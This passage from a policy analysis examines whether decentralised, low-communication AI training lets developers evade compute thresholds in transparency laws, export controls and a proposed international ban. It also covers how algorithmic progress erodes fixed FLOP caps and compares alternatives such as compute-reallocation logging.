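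A developer could fairly easily evade a limit of 10^26 FLOP per customer by splitting the run across several companies. Renting 10,000 H100s from each of four companies for 100 days would reach that total. With only four replicas, the developer would lose little training progress, and about 6 per cent more compute would make up for the loss, judging by the DiLoCo tests of Charles and colleagues. Each replica could also be much larger than one at a 16-chip site.

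Some earlier rules were even weaker. According to Harned, Executive Order 14110's test for models that could assist cyberattacks applied only if a single large datacentre supplied the 10^26 operations. Splitting the run between two datacentres would have avoided it. SB 1047 used similar figures for computing clusters but dropped the single-datacentre condition.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the opposing case. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said that only about a dozen companies own datacentres that could supply a frontier run, even one split across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. If the cloud companies shared this information, a customer renting 10,000 H100s from each of four companies would stand out.

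Ball is right about how such rules are worded, and Transformer is right about who could exploit them at frontier scale. Both articles predate Covenant-72B, and some of their technical doubts are now out of date. Ball did not know whether training could work across datacentres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B's participants have since trained a model across separately owned datacentres, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo tests training on mixed chips, though only on two generations of Google's own. Transformer expected scattered sites to need large new fibre connections that governments could easily see, but low-communication training has greatly weakened that argument. The argument about cost and ownership still holds for frontier runs, but not for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which needs only 32 chips.

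Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning could make scattered training easier, because the machines exchange updates less often. INTELLECT-2 supports this, although its developers started from an existing model.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict the supply of chips, regardless of how buyers use them. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any improvement that decentralised projects make.

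Rahman's model supports this, since a 34-site run takes 2.7 times as many operations as a central one for the same progress. A country short of chips would make the shortage worse by spreading them over tiny sites. It would also have little reason to, because it could put smuggled or domestically made chips in large datacentres of its own. Low-communication training would help it more by joining those datacentres, or by combining older and newer chips that it couldn't use efficiently before. Kryś and colleagues therefore suggest that controls also cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of their memory.

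An export rule with a size limit is more vulnerable to splitting. The US rule on remote access, which took effect in November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign datacentre that gives Chinese companies, among others, access to more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would take about six and a half months to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten such groups together could perform 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

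The rule deals with this by applying the limit across "linked data centers" as well as at each one, and by making operators check who owns or controls their customers. Its effect on split runs will depend partly on whether officials count datacentres as linked when they exchange data only occasionally over ordinary connections. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* identifies a simpler weakness, that the rule doesn't currently cover Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States, and also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it can use for frontier training.

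### A ban backed by registration

Under an international ban, a developer could not openly sell the model, so the authorities would have no product to investigate and would have to find the run itself. MIRI's draft already forbids split runs, but the prohibition doesn't help inspectors locate two small groups of chips.

Rahman's argument is strongest here. A registration threshold is useful only if a forbidden run needs more hardware than the threshold allows, and two sites with 16 H100s each are enough to exceed the draft's cap. Rahman accepts that the extra cost makes splitting unattractive today, but expects that some developers would pay it if regulation stopped them from training openly. Ball objects more broadly, comparing attempts to control AI development to the war on drugs and predicting that they would push much of the work into secrecy. A ban would give developers far more reason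 to hide their work than a transparency law does.

Rahman argues that chip registers, whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would together make split runs detectable again. This is convincing for runs split across thousands of sites, but doubtful when there are only two. The same measures could make a run of 10^26 FLOP very risky to attempt and still miss one of 10^24.

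A missed run of that size would break the treaty but might not defeat its purpose. If dangerous abilities begin far above 10^24 FLOP, some small violations of the cap would still fall short of the danger. A government could deliberately set the cap low to create this margin. For example, to prevent runs of 10^25 FLOP, it could ban those above 10^24 and concentrate its searches on networks large enough to go well beyond the cap. But the size of the margin is unknown because nobody knows where the danger begins.

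The draft's limit on post-training is lower, and a single site could exceed it, so post-training needs a separate answer. Kryś and colleagues also warn that if a network really had no central control, the authorities might have nobody to order to stop, and the remaining participants could keep training after some had left.

### Better algorithms and fixed caps

Better algorithms weaken a cap fixed in FLOP even if nobody splits a run. For current conditions, Rahman uses a threefold yearly improvement, which Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for pre-training.

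Individual comparisons can suggest much faster progress. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. If such a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V3, it used 7.2×10^23 FLOP, or 1/29 of the estimate for GPT-4. That would be roughly a ninefold improvement a year, which is probably too high as a general rate because a small model can match a larger one on selected tests without matching it overall. At the low end, Rahman assumes an improvement of 1.5 times a year under a treaty that restricts research.

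The table shows how long three runs would take at each of these rates to match the projected October 2026 frontier of 4×10^27 FLOP. It uses Rahman's quality-adjusted figures for the split runs and assumes that new algorithms help small runs as much as large ones.

| Run | 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 9 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster at the draft treaty's cap, 10^24 FLOP | 20 years | 7.5 years | 3.8 years |
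| 34 sites, 6.4×10^24 FLOP | 16 years | 5.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 4,706 sites, 2.1×10^25 FLOP | 13 years | 4.8 years | 2.4 years |

If algorithms improve at the threefold rate, a permitted run at the cap would match today's frontier in seven and a half years. The largest split run would match it less than three years sooner. Over a long period, better algorithms therefore weaken a fixed cap more than splitting does.

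They also make splitting much cheaper. After two years of threefold annual progress, a developer would need only 2.3×10^24 FLOP to match the model from the 4,706-site run. Rahman's seven-site run provides more than that for $6.3 million instead of $3.8 billion. If progress were 1.5-fold a year, the developer would still need 9.3×10^24 FLOP, which takes between 101 and 625 sites. How long a registration threshold stayed useful would therefore depend largely on how well a research ban worked.

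Whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on the rule's purpose. The EU wants to identify the most advanced models, so it may have to raise its threshold as the frontier advances. A ban on dangerous abilities would have to lower its cap as algorithms improve. Ball argues that a fixed threshold covers more small companies as compute gets cheaper, while a higher one misses efficient models with the same abilities. He adds that models such as OpenAI's o1 perform better when they use more compute to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

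EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold because it was about 100 times below the training compute of the leading models and could burden smaller developers. California requires a yearly review of its definitions from January 2027. The reviewers must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. A threshold based only on a developer's own estimate would have difficulty meeting that test.

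Another approach is to limit what a company does with all its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every workload and disclose how much of their compute goes to improving capabilities. In their example, a company would slow development by cutting that share from 66 to 20 per cent. Splitting a run would not change the total, and the log would also include experiments that lead to better algorithms. The count would still miss undeclared chips. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in December 2025 is 1.7 million H100-equivalents. An error of 6 per cent of that would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest split run in Rahman's table needs.
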